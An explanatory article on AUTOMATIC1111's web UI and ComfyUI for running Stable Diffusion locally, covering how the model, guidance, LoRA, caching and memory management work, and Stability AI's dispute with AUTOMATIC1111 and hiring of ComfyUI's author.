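# Stability AI, AUTOMATIC1111 and ComfyUI: the community interfaces for Stable Diffusion

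## How Stable Diffusion makes an image and what an interface adds

AUTOMATIC1111's web UI and ComfyUI are free programs that let people run Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions, on their own computers. Stability AI released the model in August 2022 as a set of files and some research code, without a program that an ordinary user could install and open. Volunteers wrote the interfaces that most people used to run the model at home.

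### What the August 2022 release contained

Researchers got access to Stable Diffusion first. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich with leading the work, for which Stability AI supplied the computing power. The public release followed on 22 August. A week later, Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing."

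Stable Diffusion was released with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the trained model's numerical parameters and run them. The weights came in a checkpoint, a single file of a few gigabytes, and anyone with the file could write a program that ran the model in any mathematically possible way. DALL-E, by contrast, ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI chose which controls its users had.

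Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* linked to the weights, the code and a model card, a document that describes how the developers trained the model and where it fails. The company recommended version 1.4 of the weights. The software included a safety classifier that was on by default and that users could adjust. People who did not want to run the software themselves could use DreamStudio, the company's website.

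The licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), comes from CompVis, the research group behind the model, and is named after a family of "responsible AI" licences. It grants everyone a free and irrevocable right to copy, change and redistribute the model, and the licensor claims no rights in the images users make. In return, users accept a list of forbidden uses, including breaking the law, harming minors, harassment and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must bind the next user to the same list. The licensor also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", though it is hard to see how anyone could do this to a copy that someone else has downloaded.

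Without an interface, a user worked from the command line. The instructions in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion* begin with conda, a tool that installs a set of Python libraries in compatible versions. The user created and activated a conda environment, downloaded a checkpoint and linked it into a particular folder. The user then typed a command to run a script, txt2img.py, with the prompt in quotation marks. To set the seed, number of steps, height or width, the user added an option for each to the command. By default, the script made 512×512 images in 50 steps. Changing an existing picture required a different script.

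A programmer could do all this in an afternoon. But in *runwayml stable diffusion*, a page of notes on installing Runway's copy of the code, Santilli called it "much more of a library setup" and wished somebody would package it for end users.

### From prompt to picture

The prompt goes first to the text encoder, a network named CLIP. The program cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. CLIP processes these vectors together and turns them into a new list of vectors that represents the whole prompt. It accepts only 77 tokens at a time. On the Latent Space podcast, ComfyUI's author, comfyanonymous, described the usual workaround, which is to cut a long prompt into chunks of 77 tokens, encode each one separately, and join the results. Comfyanonymous called this "not ideal", but users who write long prompts expect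 the last words to have some effect.

The program also fills an array of 64×64×4 numbers, called the latent, with random noise. The seed determines this noise, so a user can reproduce an image by reusing the seed with the same settings.

Next comes the largest part of the model, a network of 860 million parameters known as a U-Net. CompVis trained it on a single task. Take the latent of a real picture, add a known amount of noise, and have the network predict from the mixture what the noise was. In the notation of Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, training minimises the average of

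‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the noise that went in, z_t the noisy latent, t the noise level, τ(y) the encoded prompt, and ε_θ the network's guess. The prompt enters through a mechanism named cross-attention. At several layers of the U-Net, each position in the latent takes in a weighted mixture of the text vectors, with weights that depend on what is at that position. One region can therefore respond mainly to "fox" and another to "mountain".

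To make a new image, the sampler uses these guesses to remove noise. A noisy latent is z_t = αz + σε, so a guess at the noise ε gives an estimate of the clean latent, z ≈ (z_t − σε)/α. For example, if α is 0.8, σ is 0.6, one entry of the noisy latent is 1.1, and the U-Net predicts noise of 0.5 there, the estimated clean value is (1.1 − 0.3)/0.8 = 1.0. Early estimates are rough because the latent is nearly all noise, so the sampler moves only part of the way toward this estimate, to a slightly less noisy latent, and runs the U-Net again. Samplers differ in how they compute the move and in whether they add a little fresh noise each time.

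After the last step, the VAE's decoder turns the latent into pixels in one pass. To change an existing picture, the program uses the VAE's encoder to turn it into a latent, adds some noise, and starts from there. A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls how much noise it adds, and so how far the result may differ from the original.

### Why a home graphics card was enough

A 512×512 colour image has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values. Its latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. The U-Net runs on the latent dozens of times for each run of the decoder.

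The idea behind this design is that most of the data in a picture describes detail that people can barely see. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels and processed all that detail at every step. Rombach and colleagues cited one leading pixel model that needed about five days on an A100, a data-centre card, to produce 50,000 images. They instead used an autoencoder, trained once, to strip out the imperceptible detail, so that the diffusion model had to learn only the composition and content.

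Working with 48 times fewer values makes generation faster, but not by a factor of 48. In a test of filling in missing parts of pictures, latent models produced 512×512 images about five times as fast as a pixel model, and the gain was at least 2.7 times across all speed measures. Those latent models shrank each side of the image by a factor of four, whereas Stable Diffusion shrinks it by eight. Factors from 4 to 16 worked well, but at 32 too much information was lost and image quality stalled. Some loss remains at any setting, and CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists the lossy autoencoder among the model's known limitations.

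The weights also have to fit into VRAM, the graphics card's memory. The U-Net and the text encoder together have 983 million parameters, which take up about 3.9 GB at four bytes per parameter and half that at two bytes. CompVis advised the two-byte format for cards with less than 10 GB. Stability AI said the model used 6.9 GB of VRAM at public release, an amount many gaming cards had.

ComfyUI's author told Latent Space that pixel models are "just too slow" and that the latent space is the reason Stable Diffusion became popular. The speed measurements support the first claim. The second probably overstates the technique's role, since a fast model that nobody could download would have reached far fewer people.

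### Guidance and the negative prompt

The procedure described so far follows the prompt rather loosely. To strengthen its effect, programs run the U-Net twice at each step on the same latent, once with the prompt and once with a second text, and combine the two noise predictions:

prediction = negative + s × (positive − negative)

Here "positive" is the prediction made with the prompt, "negative" is the prediction made with the second text, and s is the guidance scale, which most interfaces label CFG. If the negative prediction for one entry of the latent is 0.2 and the positive is 0.3, then at s = 7.5, the default in CompVis' script, the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. The combined prediction is far beyond the positive one, in the direction away from the second text.

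At s = 1 the result is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is the positive prediction. The negative term cancels whatever its value, so a program can skip the second run. Fifty steps then take 50 runs of the U-Net instead of 100. ComfyUI's creator told Latent Space that at a setting of 1.0, the negative prompt does nothing and sampling is twice as fast.

Two Google researchers, Ho and Salimans, introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They wrote it as (1 + w) × positive − w × negative, which is the same formula with s = 1 + w, and left the second input blank. One network can handle both cases only if its training includes blank inputs, so CompVis dropped the caption from 10% of the examples when training versions 1.3 and 1.4.

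In Ho and Salimans' tests, stronger guidance made individual images clearer but the collection less varied. They scored the images by how confidently a classifier recognised what was in them (higher is better) and by how far the whole collection differed from real photographs (lower is better). On 64×64 images, raising w from 0.1 to 4 increased the first score from 66 to 260 but worsened the second from 1.55 to 26.22. Strongly guided images also had saturated colours. The default of 7.5 in CompVis' script corresponds to w = 6.5, well beyond the range they tested. Their models worked from category labels, not prompts, so the figures do not carry over directly, but users of Stable Diffusion are familiar with the side effect. ComfyUI's author compares the guidance scale to a contrast control and suggests lowering it when an image looks overdone.

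OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen also used guidance, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), but open weights let the public modify how it was used. CompVis' script always left the second text empty and had no option for filling it in. A program with a second text box lets users write "blurry, extra fingers" there to push the image away from those things, without retraining the model. This second text, known as the negative prompt, became a standard feature of the community interfaces.

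### LoRA: small files that change a large model

Holding the weights also means being able to change them. Retraining a whole model takes a lot of memory and yields another checkpoint of several gigabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a cheaper way while working on language models at Microsoft. They left each original weight matrix W as it was and trained a correction to it, made by multiplying two thin matrices:

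W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number. A 1024×1024 matrix has 1,048,576 entries. With r = 8, B and A have 8,192 entries each, so the correction takes 16,384 numbers, 64 times fewer than the full matrix. Training starts with B at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. The method assumes that the change needed to learn a new task is much simpler than the model itself. This assumption held up well for language models. Hu and colleagues matched or beat full retraining on several of them, and for GPT-3 they cut the file for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

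A programmer known as cloneofsimo was the first to try the method on Stable Diffusion, according to Hugging Face's *Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models (LoRA)*. The resulting files were only 1 to 6 MB, "easy to share and download", according to the description of that code preserved in *Using LoRA to fine tune on illustration dataset*. The description also introduces a multiplier on the correction, which lets a user apply a style at half strength, for example.

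ComfyUI adds a LoRA's correction to the model's weights before sampling starts. This causes a short delay, but the model then runs at its normal speed. The LoRA file records only a difference from a particular set of weights, so the user must already have those weights or closely related ones. People don't have the weights of a model they can reach only through a company's website, so they can't apply a stranger's LoRA to it.

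### The work left to the interface

Stability AI's *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, a statement to the US House of Representatives in May 2023, describes open release as a process in which the company publishes a model, developers build on it, and users "then access these models through a hosted application". People who ran Stable Diffusion at home had no hosted application, so an interface on their own computer had to provide that access.

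An interface can simplify installation by setting up the Python libraries itself, so the user doesn't have to run the conda commands. Many people without programming experience would have given up at that step. The interface then has to find the checkpoints on the disk, load the chosen one, and combine it with the right VAE and any LoRA files.

Managing VRAM is less visible and harder. ComfyUI's author called it the most painful part of the program to get right. Loading a 10 GB model can take several seconds, so a program should keep models on the card between images. If it keeps too many, the card runs out of memory, or NVIDIA's Windows driver starts moving data into the computer's ordinary memory and image generation becomes very slow. ComfyUI estimates how much memory the next step will need and removes just enough to make room. A mistake here can stop a card from running a model at all.

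The interface also determines which settings people can change. The sampler, number of steps, seed, guidance scale and negative prompt are inputs to the calculation, and a program may show them, hide them or fix them at a default. AUTOMATIC1111's web UI presents them in a form, while ComfyUI presents them in a graph of connected steps.

Both programs also accept code from outsiders, as extensions in the web UI and custom nodes in ComfyUI. A volunteer who reads about a new technique can add it to the interface without asking Stability AI or, in most cases, the interface's author.

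## How AUTOMATIC1111's web UI and ComfyUI work

AUTOMATIC1111's web UI and ComfyUI run the same checkpoints and perform much the same calculation, but they differ in how much of it a user can rearrange without writing code.

### A form over a fixed sequence

The repository of AUTOMATIC1111's *Stable Diffusion web UI* dates from 22 August 2022, the day Stable Diffusion was publicly released. AUTOMATIC1111, a pseudonymous programmer, credits an anonymous user of the message board 4chan with the initial script.

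That script used Gradio, a Python library that creates a web page for controlling a machine-learning program. The programmer declares text boxes, sliders and buttons in Python and links each button to a Python function. When the user presses a button, Gradio passes the contents of the boxes to the function and displays the result. The page opens in a browser, but the program runs on the user's own computer.

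In the web UI, the Generate button starts a sequence whose order the user can't change. The program loads the chosen checkpoint, encodes both prompts, makes noise from the seed, runs the sampler, decodes the latent and saves the picture. Users set the values in a form, where they can also turn on optional stages such as a network that repairs faces. The program also writes the settings into the image file, so a user can recover them by dragging the picture onto the page.

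A separate tab handles image-to-image generation. It includes inpainting, in which the user paints over part of a picture and the program regenerates only that part. At each step, the program restores the original latent outside the painted area.

Users can also weight individual words. Each pair of brackets multiplies a word's weight by 1.1, so ((tuxedo)) means the same as (tuxedo:1.21). The web UI multiplies the word's encoded vectors by the weight, then rescales the whole prompt to keep its average unchanged. ComfyUI accepts similar brackets but does a different calculation. Comfyanonymous told Latent Space that it starts from the encoding of an empty prompt and moves toward the real one, or past it:

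weighted = empty + w × (prompt − empty)

If one entry is 0.1 for the empty prompt and 0.6 for the real one, a weight of 1.2 gives 0.1 + 1.2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.7. A weighted prompt copied from one program to the other will therefore give a somewhat different picture. The method works with the version of CLIP in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where each output vector stays close to the word it came from. Comfyanonymous said that it doesn't work at all with T5-XXL, a deeper text encoder that some newer models use.

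Outside developers can add to the web UI with scripts and extensions. A script appears in a menu on the form and can run the whole sequence many times. The X/Y/Z plot script, for example, makes a picture for every combination of a few settings and arranges the results in a grid. An extension is a folder of code that the program loads when it starts. The sequence contains named points, called callbacks, where the program runs any functions that extensions have registered.

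AUTOMATIC1111 added callbacks as the need arose, according to the project's changelog. Version 1.5.0 added one that runs just before the second pass of the high-res fix, and version 1.10.0 added one that runs before every use of the sampler. Several extensions can register at the same point, and their order can affect the result, so version 1.9.0 gave users a page for reordering them. Where no callback exists, an extension has to overwrite part of the running program, and a later update may break the extension.

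### A graph of connected steps

Comfyanonymous, a software engineer with no experience of image models, discovered Stable Diffusion in October 2022 and began by using the web UI. Work on ComfyUI started on 1 January 2023, and the first version came out on 16 January. Comfyanonymous told Latent Space that other developers were all trying to make their interfaces easy, so the aim was "a powerful interface that's not easy to use".

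Each node in ComfyUI does one job. The Load Checkpoint node, for instance, reads a checkpoint and outputs the model that removes the noise, the text encoder and the VAE. The user draws a link from an output to an input on another node. ComfyUI only allows links between compatible types, so a user can't connect an image output to a number input. Settings such as the number of steps are boxes to fill in on the node, and some can take their value from another node instead.

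ComfyUI uses the same sampler node, KSampler, for text-to-image and image-to-image. With an empty latent and the denoising strength at maximum, the node generates a picture from the prompt alone. With the latent of an existing picture and a lower strength, it reworks that picture. AUTOMATIC1111's web UI puts the two tasks in separate tabs.

Pressing Ctrl+Enter in ComfyUI adds the current graph to a queue. The user can keep editing and queue more versions while the first runs. Another shortcut puts a job at the front of the queue.

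Comfyanonymous used this freedom early on to give different parts of a picture their own prompts. At each step, the program runs the model once for the area where the fox should be, once for the area with the mountain, and once for the whole picture, then averages the predictions. Comfyanonymous posted the technique on Reddit under the name "area composition", and it brought ComfyUI some of its first users. MultiDiffusion, a paper on the same idea, came out about a month later.

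Users can save a workflow as a JSON file, a plain-text format, and share it. ComfyUI's save nodes can also embed the workflow in the image file. ComfyUI's *Workflow metadata* explains that this doesn't alter the visible image and that dragging the file onto the canvas restores the graph. The web UI's saved settings record the values used in a fixed sequence of steps, whereas a ComfyUI workflow also records the sequence. The workflow doesn't contain the models or the code for any custom nodes, so the recipient must already have them or install them.

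A custom node is a Python class, a template for an object in a program, that must specify its inputs and their types, its output types, the menu in which it appears, and the function to run. The example node in ComfyUI's *Properties* turns a picture into its negative with one line of arithmetic, 1 minus the image. The user decides where a custom node goes, so its author doesn't have to find a suitable point in somebody else's sequence. Comfyanonymous thinks this helped ComfyUI's community grow, but also called it "a bit too easy sometimes", since many packages now contain nearly identical nodes. Custom nodes and extensions are ordinary programs that run on the user's computer, so a malicious one can do harm.

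### The high-res fix in both programs

Early Stable Diffusion models were trained on images of about 512×512 pixels and tended to produce duplicated heads or limbs at much larger sizes. The usual remedy was the high-res fix, in which the program makes a small image, enlarges it, adds some noise, and runs the sampler again to fill in detail. The small image sets the composition, so the second pass is less likely to duplicate anything.

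The web UI had the high-res fix, as a checkbox, by the end of September 2022. *Upscaling methods in ComfyUI*, a user's article on the model-sharing site Civitai, traces the procedure in the web UI's code. The program decodes the small latent into a picture, enlarges it with the chosen upscaling model, encodes it again, and runs an image-to-image pass.

This feature led comfyanonymous to write a new program. Its early version had few settings, so comfyanonymous edited the web UI's code to try a different sampler and step count in the second pass. The next experiment was to use a different model in that pass, but building that into the web UI looked harder than writing a new interface.

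TechTactician's *Latent Upscaling in ComfyUI* lists the nine nodes needed for basic latent upscaling. The example below uses 20 steps in the first pass and 10 in the second.

| Node | Takes in | Passes on | Reruns if only the second pass changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load Checkpoint | file name | model, text encoder, VAE | no |
| CLIP Text Encode | text encoder, prompt | encoded prompt | no |
| CLIP Text Encode | text encoder, negative prompt | encoded negative prompt | no |
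| Empty Latent Image | width and height (512×512) | 64×64 latent | no |
| KSampler, 20 steps | model, both encoded prompts, latent | 64×64 latent | no |
| Upscale Latent By, factor 2 | latent | 128×128 latent | no |
| KSampler, 10 steps | model, both encoded prompts, enlarged latent | 128×128 latent | yes |
| VAE Decode | latent, VAE | 1024×1024 image | yes |
| Save Image | image | file on disk | yes |

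To use a different model in the second pass, the user adds another Load Checkpoint node and links its model output to the second KSampler. If the new model has its own text encoder, the user also encodes the prompts again with that encoder. ComfyUI's *2 Pass Txt2Img (Hires fix) Examples* includes a workflow that starts a picture with the model WD1.5 beta 3 and finishes it with cardosAnime.

A user can pass a latent directly from one model to another only if both use the same latent space, meaning that the same numbers stand for the same picture. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL don't, so a user combining them has to decode the latent to pixels and encode it again with the second model's VAE. Upscalers such as ESRGAN also require this decoding and re-encoding because they work on pixels.

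### Rerunning only what has changed

Suppose the user likes the composition but finds the second pass too strong, and lowers its strength setting. ComfyUI keeps the outputs of nodes from the previous run. It works backwards from the nodes that produce a final result, here Save Image, to find which nodes feeding them might now give a different result. By default, it reruns a node if any of the node's inputs or settings has changed. The second KSampler has a new strength value, so it runs its 10 steps again, and ComfyUI then decodes and saves the new image. The first KSampler has the same model, prompts, latent and seed, so ComfyUI reuses its stored output latent and skips its 20 steps.

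This works only with a fixed seed. If the first KSampler gets a new random seed for each run, its output changes, and all 30 steps run again. Editing the prompt also reruns all the steps, since both samplers depend on it. To vary the prompt for the second pass alone, the user can give the second sampler its own CLIP Text Encode node.

By skipping the first 20 of 30 steps, the cache saves only about a third of the sampling computation. The enlarged latent has four times as many positions, so each step of the second pass takes roughly four times the computation, or more. If a first-pass step counts as 1 unit, the first pass takes 20 units and the 10 steps of the second pass take 40.

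In the web UI, pressing Generate again repeats both passes. Since version 1.6.0, the program has stored encoded prompts between runs by default, but encoding a prompt takes very little time compared with sampling. Users can avoid repeating the first pass by making the small picture on its own, sending it to the image-to-image tab and running the second pass there by hand.

Some nodes need a better test for changes than the default one. If a user edits a picture on disk and saves it under the same name, the Load Image node's settings don't change. The node therefore computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and ComfyUI compares it with the hash from the previous run. A node that should always run can return NaN ("not a number"), because NaN isn't equal even to itself. Returning "True" to report a change makes ComfyUI treat the node as unchanged, since it equals the "True"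 from the previous run. The documentation suggests that this hasn't been corrected because a fix might break existing nodes.

ComfyUI's developers have since rewritten the engine. The original version began at the final node and called each earlier node as needed. ComfyUI's *Execution model inversion guide* describes the new version, which sorts the nodes so that each one runs after those it depends on. The program can now hold off computing an input until a node needs it, and a node can expand into several others during a run, which makes loops possible. Custom nodes that had overwritten parts of the old engine were likely to stop working, so ComfyUI's add-ons can break in the same way as the web UI's extensions.

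### Fitting the model into memory

AUTOMATIC1111 lists support for cards with 4 GB of VRAM and mentions reports of the web UI working with 2 GB. Users whose cards have little VRAM must choose a low-memory option themselves when they start the program. The --medvram option keeps only one of the three main parts of the model (text encoder, U-Net and VAE) on the card at a time. The --lowvram option also splits up the U-Net, which saves more memory but makes generation much slower.

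ComfyUI manages memory automatically and, according to its developers, can run large models on graphics cards with as little as 1 GB of memory. For most of its history, it estimated how much memory each step would need before running it. If the estimate was too low, the run could crash, and if it was too high, ComfyUI unloaded weights it would soon have to reload.

By May 2026, ComfyUI's developers were refining Dynamic VRAM, a replacement for the estimate, for Nvidia cards on Windows and Linux. *Dynamic VRAM in ComfyUI* describes how it works. When a model loads, the program reserves a range of memory addresses for the weights, which takes up no VRAM. It allocates VRAM for a layer's weights only when the calculation reaches that layer. If there is room, the weights stay on the card for the next step. Otherwise, the program copies them into a temporary space, runs the layer and reuses the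 space for another layer.

The program gives priority to the model in use and can remove the weights of models it loaded earlier to make room. Once the card's memory is full, the program marks the point beyond which weights no longer fit, so that it doesn't try to load them at every step. The developers tested the system on a video model with 56 GB of weights, using an RTX 5060, a consumer card, in a computer with 32 GB of ordinary memory. They reported large speed gains, but compared the system only with their own previous one.

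### Ease, control and the criticisms of the web UI

The web UI is easier for a beginner who wants one picture. The user types a prompt and presses a button, while even a basic ComfyUI graph has about seven nodes, and a missing link between them stops the run. ComfyUI's developers have tried to make it easier with ready-made templates and with App Mode, which lets people run a complex workflow through a simple form without seeing the graph, though someone still has to build the workflow first.

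Comfyanonymous, who makes a rival program and so is hardly neutral, has criticised the web UI on several grounds. The complaint about the high-res fix was fair when ComfyUI began but was outdated within the year. AUTOMATIC1111 added a choice of sampler and prompts for the second pass in version 1.3.0, and a choice of checkpoint in version 1.6.0. Comfyanonymous acknowledged to Latent Space that the feature had since gained many options.

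However, each of these options needed new code for one particular combination. The web UI's developers later added a setting that controls how the high-res fix works with SDXL's second model, the refiner. They also fixed a bug that gave the second pass the wrong encoded prompts when a LoRA was active. In ComfyUI, users can set up such combinations themselves with the existing nodes, but they also have to find their own mistakes.

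A second criticism concerns Gradio. Comfyanonymous considers it perfect for a quick demonstration but would avoid it for software that has to last, because it joins the front end (the page the user sees) to the back end (the code that runs the model) and makes the program "a huge mess". According to the changelog, version 1.6.0 split two central files into many smaller ones, which suggests that the web UI's own developers found the code too tangled. But the web UI can run without the page, using an option called --nowebui, and other programs can request images through its API.

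ComfyUI has had a separate front end from the beginning, partly because comfyanonymous didn't enjoy web development and connected an existing JavaScript library, LiteGraph, to the back end. The separation made it easy for other programs, such as a plugin for the painting program Krita, to use ComfyUI without its web page. In August 2024, ComfyUI switched to a new front end with its own repository, and users can choose which version to run. Even so, comfyanonymous admitted that the front end had been "neglected for a long time".

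The hardest claim to check is that the web UI was so inefficient that most people couldn't run SDXL on it. AUTOMATIC1111 added SDXL support in version 1.5.0. The next version added a low-memory option just for SDXL and reduced the memory needed to create models, and version 1.10.0 included many speed improvements. The web UI therefore had room to improve, but only timed runs of both programs on the same graphics cards could show how far it lagged behind ComfyUI.

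### Forks and alternatives

Other developers tried different combinations of form, graph and engine. Forge, by the ControlNet researcher Lvmin Zhang, kept the web UI's form but replaced the code that loads models and manages memory, partly with code adapted from ComfyUI. SD.Next, Vladimir Mandic's fork of the web UI, added Hugging Face's Diffusers library as another way to run models, and broader support for AMD and Intel hardware. SwarmUI puts a form in front of ComfyUI's engine, lets users switch to the graph when the form is too limiting, and can distribute jobs among several graphics cards. InvokeAI began as Lincoln Stein's fork of the original Stable Diffusion code and became a painting tool with a layered canvas on which users extend and repaint pictures. AUTOMATIC1111, in turn, credits InvokeAI with one of the web UI's optimisations. The web UI now gets only occasional fixes, according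 to TechTactician's *Automatic1111 Stable Diffusion WebUI All Basic Settings Explained*, so its users increasingly depend on forks to support newer models.

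## Stability AI's dealings with the interface developers

In October 2022, Stability AI banned AUTOMATIC1111 from its Discord chat server for Stable Diffusion users. At the time, most people who ran the model at home used AUTOMATIC1111's web UI. Eight months later, the company hired ComfyUI's creator.

### The NovelAI leak and the ban

The ban followed a leak at NovelAI, a subscription story-writing service that had begun selling image generation on 3 October. Its image models were modified versions of Stable Diffusion. Within days, NovelAI reported that some of its software and source code had leaked, and its models were soon circulating too. guide.novelai.dev's *新闻* ("News"), a Chinese-language log of Stable Diffusion news, records the events that followed.

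AUTOMATIC1111 added support for hypernetworks to the web UI. A hypernetwork here is a small extra network that alters the text vectors before they enter the U-Net's cross-attention layers, which pushes the model toward a style or subject without changing the checkpoint. NovelAI's leaked models used hypernetworks, so the new code let people run them properly at home. A version from 11 October also had a noise setting that, when set to 31337, brought the results close to those of NovelAI's own service.

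According to a Reddit post cited in the log, Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive, accused AUTOMATIC1111 of stealing code. AUTOMATIC1111 denied this and said the hypernetwork code drew on older research that was already open source. As proof, AUTOMATIC1111 pointed to a public copy of the disputed function dated 21 December 2021, eight months before Stable Diffusion's release. If both programs took the function from the same public source, their matching lines are not evidence of theft.

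A moderator of the Discord server then asked AUTOMATIC1111 to remove the feature, because NovelAI's main developers believed the code must have come from the leak. AUTOMATIC1111 refused, saying the code was original and that NovelAI hadn't invented hypernetworks, and was then banned.

Mostaque defended the decision in a question session with users, published as a lightly edited transcript in imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. He praised "a wonderful web UI" that had opened Stable Diffusion to many more people. But he said Stability AI had a strict policy against supporting stolen code, because leaked models raised safety concerns and people who used stolen code might be legally liable. He said the company therefore couldn't support the web UI for the time being or keep its author on the server. Mostaque said "the buck stops with me" and that he had looked at both public and private information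 before approving the ban.

AUTOMATIC1111 had in turn accused NovelAI of copying code from the web UI, and NovelAI admitted it. According to Mostaque, NovelAI withdrew the code as soon as somebody pointed out the copying, and apologised, which "did not happen in this case". His comparison assumes that the web UI contained stolen code, which AUTOMATIC1111 denied. The private messages may have held better evidence, but Mostaque didn't describe it.

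Mostaque described the code that NovelAI had copied as AGPL code. The AGPL is an open-source licence that allows copying if people who build on the code share their version under the same terms. But the web UI had no licence in October 2022, and Mostaque said in the same answer that it wasn't open source. In *AI Horde’s AGPL3 hordelib receives DMCA take-down from hlky*, dbzer0 recalls passing it over for this reason when building the AI Horde, a network of volunteers who lend out their graphics cards. AUTOMATIC1111 added the AGPL only in January 2023. An author who grants no licence keeps all the rights, so NovelAI probably had even less permission to copy than Mostaque's wording implied.

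It is unclear whether Stability AI ever lifted the ban. Mostaque invited an appeal and said none had arrived. The log at guide.novelai.dev runs to 12 December 2022 and has no entry for a reversal. It records that on 13 October the web UI disappeared from the pinned guide on r/StableDiffusion, the model's main forum on Reddit.

The ban seems to have had little effect on the program. Mostaque stressed that the company had left the code up on GitHub, and told users who disliked the server's rules to set up their own communities. Comfyanonymous remembers the web UI as the program everyone was using at the time. According to the log, work was in progress on 24 November to run Stable Diffusion 2, the company's new model, in the web UI. Volunteers were bringing Stability AI's model to its home users through a program the company had said it couldn't support.

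### SDXL and the hiring of ComfyUI's author

Stability AI's next major release, SDXL, consisted of two models, a base model and a refiner. Researchers trained the base model in the normal way and the refiner on latents with little noise left, where mostly fine detail remains to be worked out. Comfyanonymous told Latent Space that the company wanted to publish both and found during testing that running one after the other improved the pictures. In a typical run of 20 steps, the base model does the first 17 and passes its still slightly noisy latent to the refiner for the last three.

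Chaining models like this was awkward in the web UI but easy in ComfyUI. The SDXL team noticed and, according to comfyanonymous, decided "let's hire that guy". Comfyanonymous joined Stability AI in June 2023, five months after ComfyUI's first release.

Stability AI published the code for SDXL 0.9 before the weights, and comfyanonymous added support for the model to ComfyUI. The company then gave the weights to people who signed up for early access, many of them with university email addresses, and the weights leaked. "Of course it's going to leak if you do that," comfyanonymous said. The company had reason to expect the leak, since Mostaque had told users in 2022 that the weights of the original Stable Diffusion leaked when Stability AI shared them with academics.

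According to comfyanonymous, ComfyUI was the only easy way to run the leaked files, and comfyanonymous, by then a Stability AI employee, fixed some of the problems people ran into. AUTOMATIC1111 had lost access to the Discord server for making another company's leaked models usable. The cases differ in that comfyanonymous worked from code Stability AI had published, and the leaked model was the company's own, which it released in finished form as SDXL 1.0 on 26 July 2023. Still, support for leaked models had counted as a safety problem in October 2022, and nine months later it was good publicity for a program written by a Stability AI employee.

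ComfyUI got a burst of attention in March, when a YouTuber named Olivio made a video about it, but comfyanonymous credits SDXL with making it popular. According to comfyanonymous, the web UI's support for SDXL was rushed, and anyone without a top-end card such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 "had no choice" but to use ComfyUI.

Part of this is plausible. SDXL's U-Net has about 2.6 billion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor's. At two bytes each, they take up about 5.2 GB, and the text encoders, the refiner and the calculation also need memory. The web UI soon gained a low-memory option for SDXL, which suggests that its users had been struggling with memory.

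Forge, the fork of the web UI that borrowed memory code from ComfyUI, also provides some indirect evidence. According to figures published at its launch in February 2024, it was 30 to 45% faster than the web UI on cards with 8 GB of VRAM and 60 to 75% faster on cards with 6 GB. The web UI was evidently still handling cards with little memory badly more than six months after SDXL came out. But these figures only compare speed, so they don't show that the web UI was unable to generate images on those cards.

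Users of the web UI could also run the refiner, so "no choice" is an overstatement. They could make a picture with the base model, send it to the image-to-image tab, and run the refiner on it there at a strength of 0.25. The result isn't quite the same, because the refiner then starts from a finished picture. People shared this workaround while they waited for the web UI to support the refiner properly. ComfyUI was probably the only practical option for many owners of graphics cards with little memory, and a more convenient one for everybody else. The refiner had brought comfyanonymous to Stability AI, but people "have mostly forgotten about it".

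### How far Stability AI depended on the interfaces

ComfyUI was a useful research tool for Stability AI because it let researchers try combinations of models faster. The company could have managed without it, since its researchers were professional model builders who could chain two models together in a script. The company also turned to other volunteers. In *The Birth of Haidra and the Join With Nivenly*, dbzer0 describes spending about a month helping it test SDXL before release, with a beta version running on the AI Horde. The Horde's own worker program used a library that dbzer0 calls "completely based on ComfyUI", although Stability AI may have supplied its own machines for these tests.

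Stability AI relied more heavily on ComfyUI when it released models. In its model cards for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (June 2024) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (October 2024), it recommended ComfyUI for running the models locally. A staff member known as mcmonkey4eva developed the company's own interface, StableSwarmUI (since renamed SwarmUI), which also ran on ComfyUI's engine.

Stable Cascade suggests that an interface alone could not make a model succeed. Comfyanonymous considered the model a step up from SDXL. He told Latent Space that it was ready about three months before its release in early 2024 but was held up in red teaming, the stage at which testers look for harmful uses. Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion 3 a week after Cascade came out, so people waited for the newer model and built almost nothing on Cascade.

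Paying customers didn't need the volunteers' programs. DreamStudio was the way to try the model on the day of its public release in 2022. Willison (2022), in *22nd August 2022*, found it free to use but couldn't tell how billing would work. Fortune (2024) describes DreamStudio as the company's first product and as an easier way to use the model. Stability AI also sold other companies access through an API, where Stable Diffusion 3 was available in April 2024, two months before anyone could download its weights.

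Commercially, the community interfaces were closer to competitors, because a person who could make any number of pictures at home had little reason to buy DreamStudio credits. Mostaque didn't seem worried by this in 2022, when he told users that the company didn't "really care about making revenue at the moment".

The interfaces brought Stability AI popularity, which was valuable in itself. According to Fortune, Mostaque quickly won the backing of two prominent investors, Coatue and Lightspeed Venture Partners, by pitching an "open" alternative to firms such as OpenAI. A Coatue partner celebrated the deal on LinkedIn in October 2022, the month of the ban. The pitch would have been much weaker if people who weren't programmers had been unable to run the open model.

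Mostaque told users that "just about every single web UI has a member of Stability contributing", and that the company supported open-source front ends without expecting anything in return. He gave Deforum, Majesty and Disco as examples, but not AUTOMATIC1111's web UI, which most people used. His remark is good evidence that Stability AI employed people who built interfaces, but not that the company had any part in AUTOMATIC1111's.

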